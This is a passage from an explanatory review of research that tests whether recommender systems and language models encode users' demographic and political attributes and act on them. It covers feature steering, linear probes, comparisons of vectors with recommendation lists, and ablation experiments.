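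### Changing the features

A feature that matches a genre may still have no effect on the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) makes this point about sparse autoencoders generally. To test for an effect, Klenitskiy and colleagues set one feature to a chosen value at the last step of a user's history, rebuilt the activations, and had the recommender produce its top ten. They tried values from −10 to 10 for five genres: action, children's, fantasy, science fiction and western.

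In GPTRec, the share of the matching genre rose steadily with the feature's value, from close to zero at large negative values to very high at large positive ones. One user's list was mostly action films and thrillers. Setting the science fiction feature to 2 added several science fiction films, and setting it to 5 filled the whole list with them. Many of the new films were also action films or thrillers, so the list still reflected the user's other tastes.

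These results show that the recommender can respond to the features, but 5 is higher than most values that occur naturally. Setting a feature to 0 is a better guide to how the model normally uses it. For a user whose list was all science fiction, setting the science fiction feature to 0 removed only some of the films. Other features associated with science fiction may have kept the rest on the list. Setting the feature to −2 removed them all, but it can't normally take that value because ReLU never outputs negative numbers.

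The intervention also showed that one feature had been mislabelled. In BERT4Rec, the feature that best matched westerns had a correlation of only 0.158 with the genre. Increasing this feature greatly raised the share of war films and had little effect on westerns, so Klenitskiy and colleagues concluded that it was a war feature and that the autoencoder had found no meaningful feature for westerns. In GPTRec, the best match for westerns had a correlation of 0.436, and increasing that feature raised only the share of westerns.

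The measures of ranking accuracy and of how much of the catalogue the lists covered usually fell by less than 10% when the change was between −2 and 2. They could fall a great deal when it was beyond 5 in either direction.

Klenitskiy and colleagues then compared their features with linear probes trained on the genre labels. The probes matched the genres much better, with an average correlation of 0.7, compared with 0.44 for the features. Yet pushing the activations along the probes' directions changed the recommendations about as much as pushing them along the features' directions. The results were similar for science fiction, action and fantasy, while the probe worked better for children's films and the feature worked better for westerns. A direction that predicts an attribute more accurately is therefore not always better for steering the output.

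### Women's clothing on Amazon

In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026) tried a similar intervention on features associated with gender. They trained a matrix factorisation recommender on Amazon Fashion ratings, using only who rated what. Their sparse autoencoder had 50 features in a fixed order. They trained it to reconstruct a product's embedding roughly from the first five features alone, more accurately from the first ten, and so on, which encourages earlier features to be general and later ones specialised.

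A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, named each feature based on the products that activated it most. The researchers picked six features whose products were mainly women's clothing, lingerie and shoes. They multiplied these features by 1.5 or 0.5 and compared the top 50 recommendations for 50 users.

| Six features | Women's products | Men's products | Overlap with the original list |
|---|---|---|---|
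| Unchanged | 53% | 31% | 100% |
| Multiplied by 1.5 | 54% | 30% | 97% |
| Multiplied by 0.5 | 52% | 32% | 97% |

A change of one percentage point is about half a product on a list of 50. Alfasi and colleagues call this causal validation, and they also found that larger multipliers gradually increased the share of women's products. But they did not report what happens when six random features are changed instead. An effect this small needs that comparison, because amplifying and suppressing any set of features will usually push the share in opposite directions, and for about half of all random sets those would be the expected directions.

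It is also unclear which vectors they altered, since the autoencoder learned from product embeddings but they describe intervening on user vectors. The labels describe products, not shoppers, so a man who buys dresses for his daughter would activate the same features as a woman who buys them for herself. This makes the experiment closer to the tests for film genre than to the tests for users' sex.

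### Predicting demographics from vectors and from recommendations

Another approach is to leave the vectors unchanged and measure how much information about users reaches the recommendations. Vassøy and colleagues predicted users' sex and age group from a model's vectors, then from its lists of 40 recommended films, and compared the two results.

They measured prediction with AUC, the area under the ROC curve. An AUC of 0.6 for sex means that, for a randomly chosen woman and man, the classifier gives the woman the higher probability of being a woman 60% of the time. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

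Lists are harder to classify than vectors because there are thousands of films, most of them rare. The researchers used a neural network that took the list as input. They also calculated the share of each film's viewers who belonged to the smaller group and took the median over the list. If the median share of women is 40% for one list and 15% for another, the first list is more likely to belong to a woman.

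The basic recommender was a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses a user's viewing history into a short vector and predicts further films from it. Vassøy and colleagues compared it with three versions designed to make the vector uninformative about sex and age. Two of these, VAErel and VAE2adv, add and remove films in the user's history until the vector is less revealing. The third trains a filter to prevent a classifier from predicting the attributes.

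On MovieLens 1M, training for neutral vectors made the recommendations more alike across groups. The vectors still carried some information about users' sex and age, which classifiers could predict from them with an AUC of around 0.6. Classifiers given the recommendation lists instead did little better than chance, with an AUC close to 0.5.

The model may have stopped using the remaining information, or the classifiers may have been too weak to find it in the lists. Vassøy and colleagues took the second possibility seriously. In small artificial tests, their neural network often failed to beat 0.5, even though averaging the films' ratios would have reached about 0.6. They also looked only at the top 40 films, so they would have missed differences further down the ranking. In principle, the AUC for the lists can't exceed the AUC for the vectors, because the lists contain no more information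 about a user than the vectors that produced them.

The researchers then generated artificial datasets so that they could control how far the two groups' tastes overlapped. By default, each dataset had 4,000 items and 4,000 users, with 30% of the users in the smaller group. As the overlap changed, the ordinary VAE's AUC for lists, measured by the films' ratios, rose and fell almost linearly with its AUC for vectors, so the vectors were a good guide to the lists for a single ordinary model.

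The AUCs for vectors were a poor guide for comparing models. VAErel had a lower AUC for lists than the ordinary VAE at the same AUC for vectors, over a wide range. In artificial data where the groups' tastes were fairly similar, VAErel also had about the same AUC for lists as the filter method, although its AUC for vectors was about 0.04 higher. On MovieLens, where tastes differ more, the order was reversed. Someone who ranked these methods only by how neutral their vectors were could therefore pick the one whose recommendations differed more between groups.

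Other researchers have reported an AUC of 0.5 for vectors on datasets such as MovieLens, while Vassøy and colleagues' best model reached about 0.6. Vassøy and colleagues tested only on new users. They attribute the 0.5 results either to testing on the users the model was trained on, whose attributes it can learn to hide one by one, or to classifiers that overfitted.

Predicting attributes from recommendations also has a weakness, because lists can differ between groups even if the model has no information about the groups. Suppose 80% of women and 40% of men have seen the most popular film. A rule that offers each person the most popular film they haven't seen will offer it to the remaining 20% of women and 60% of men. Vassøy and colleagues saw this effect in their artificial data. When the groups' tastes overlapped moderately, the popularity rule had an AUC below 0.5 on the films' ratios,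 because it tended to give each group the films that the other group preferred.

Slokom, Özgöbek and Larson (2022), in *Gender In Gender Out*, looked for the same kind of signal in the top 50 films from a recommender trained on MovieLens 1M. Their measure, macro F1, combines precision and recall into a score for each group, then averages the scores so small groups count as much as large ones. Always answering "man" scores about 0.84 for men and 0 for women, which averages to 0.42.

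| Attribute | Always the most common value | Attribute withheld from the recommender | Attribute supplied to the recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.419 | 0.496 | 0.502 |
| Age | 0.182 | 0.234 | 0.243 |
| Job | 0.028 | 0.089 | 0.087 |

The recommendation lists carried a weak signal of all three attributes even when the recommender had no demographic inputs. Supplying an attribute hardly strengthened its signal and made the recommendations slightly less accurate. One explanation is that the log already contained most of what was useful about these attributes. But Slokom and colleagues did not alter the recommender's vectors, so their results don't show how the signal got from the viewing histories into the lists.

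### Political position in a recommender

Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026), in *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?*, both read and altered an attribute that a model had encoded. They trained a matrix factorisation model on about 23.5 million links to websites, shared by about 40,000 French users of Twitter (now X), to predict which other sites a user would share. The model represented each user and each site with 12 non-negative numbers. They gave it no information about politics.

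Each user's position from left to right came from a separate source, the politicians they followed, calibrated with a survey of experts on party positions. To measure how far each of the 12 numbers varied with political position, the researchers calculated

*S*(φ) = (average for users at position φ − average for all users) / standard deviation.

If far-left users average 0.12 on some number, all users average 0.02, and the standard deviation is 0.05, then *S* is 2 for the far left. Averaging the absolute value of *S* across the political scale gives a single figure for each number. Every part of the scale counts equally, however few users it contains.

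Two of the 12 numbers, L3 and L4, stood out with figures of 0.59 and 0.94. The highest figures for age and gender were only 0.16 and 0.14. The positions of news sites, which Cointet and others had sorted into political groups for an earlier study, indicate that L3 represents the right and L4 the left. The model may have used two numbers because neither can be negative, so a single number couldn't place left and right on opposite sides of zero.

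In this panel, younger users and women were further to the left, so the model might have learned age or gender rather than politics. The low figures for age and gender make this unlikely, but software had inferred both from profile photos and descriptions, and its mistakes would lower the figures. Some specific categories had stronger links with L3 and L4, up to 0.3 for age, 0.4 for an interest in ecology and 0.45 for language. Political position is therefore the best single explanation of L3 and L4, though perhaps not a complete one.

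Faverjon and colleagues then multiplied L3 and L4 by 1 − α for both users and sites. Since the model multiplies a user's numbers by a site's, the contribution of L3 and L4 to each score falls to (1 − α)² of its original size, which is a quarter at α = 0.5 and zero at α = 1.

As α rose, users on the left and right received fewer sites from their own side and more from mainstream outlets. Their recommendations became more centrist but less politically varied, because most users already received some mainstream sites and now received little else.

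The share of top-ten recommendations that were correct fell by 0.02 for users on the right and by 0.11 for those on the far left. A loss of 0.11 is substantial because the model's overall accuracy was only 0.35, though Faverjon and colleagues call both losses marginal.

This is good evidence that the recommendations depended on L3 and L4. It doesn't prove that the recommendations depended on political position itself, because deleting the two numbers also deletes everything else they contain, possibly including an interest in ecology. Faverjon and colleagues acknowledge that their observational data can't establish whether people's politics caused their positions in the model. Shrinking two other numbers that matter equally to accuracy would show how much of the effect was specific to politics.

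A companion study, *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users* (2026), examined the platform's real recommender. The researchers couldn't see inside it, so they estimated its embedding from 2.5 million friend recommendations to 682 volunteers. The estimated embedding also contained information about users' political positions. This case is more realistic, but outsiders can't shrink the recommender's internal numbers to see what effect that has.

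### Language models and indirect cues

Language models can also represent attributes that a user never states. In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) studied four models with 1 to 24 billion parameters. They trained linear probes on 2,500 artificial messages in which users stated their gender, race and class. The messages also described other people, so that the probes would learn to distinguish the user's attributes from those of, for example, a rich neighbour. Another 500 messages disclosed none of the user's attributes.

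The researchers then applied the same probes to messages that mentioned only a name, a job or a taste. In one model, Magistral, the probes predicted the usual gender of a first name with an AUC of 0.989. When users mentioned their job, the gender that the probes read from the models' activations followed the real share of women in that job, with rank correlations of 0.785 to 0.866 in the three larger models. The probes had trained on explicit statements, so they could not have memorised which jobs went with which gender.

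To test whether a model uses the gender it encodes, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti added the probe's direction for gender to the model's activations and asked it to guess whether the user was called Luna or Max. The guesses shifted with the strength of the change. This shows that the direction can influence an answer, at least when the question is nearly about gender itself.

In a separate test, one model suggested dance and zumba twice as often to users with female-sounding names. But the name could have affected the suggestions without going through the gender direction. Removing that direction and checking whether the difference disappeared would test whether the suggestions depend on it.

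The attributes were also much less hidden than in LRML. Language models learn from text that contains words such as "she" and "nurse" together. In one model with public training data, the gender associated with a job had a correlation of 0.795 with the share of women described as doing that job in the data. A recommender trained only on a log has no such text to learn from, so success with language models is weak evidence of how well a recommender would do.

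### Which test for which question

| Test | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the attribute from vectors | The information is there to read | Whether the output depends on it |
| Predict the attribute from recommendations | Groups receive different recommendations | Whether the vectors are the cause |
| Train for neutral vectors | A model can recommend with less of the information | What the original model relied on |
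| Amplify a feature or direction | The model can respond to it | Whether it matters at normal strength |
| Remove a feature or direction | The output normally depends on what was removed | Whether that was the attribute or something correlated with it |

For LRML, the most informative experiment would be to remove information about users' jobs from the trained model. A researcher could train probes for job on some of the users, delete the probes' directions from the other users' vectors, and compare the new top-ten lists with the old ones. As a control, the researcher would delete random directions that account for the same amount of variation. If deleting the probes' directions made the lists of users with different jobs more similar than deleting random directions did, the model had been using information correlated with job.

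The researcher would also have to decide where to delete the information about job. LRML computes its score from both the user's embedding and the relation vector, and either could carry that information. Deleting it from the relation vector alone might change nothing, even if the model relied heavily on job, because the user's embedding would still carry it. Deleting it from the embedding before the model computes the attention weights would affect both.
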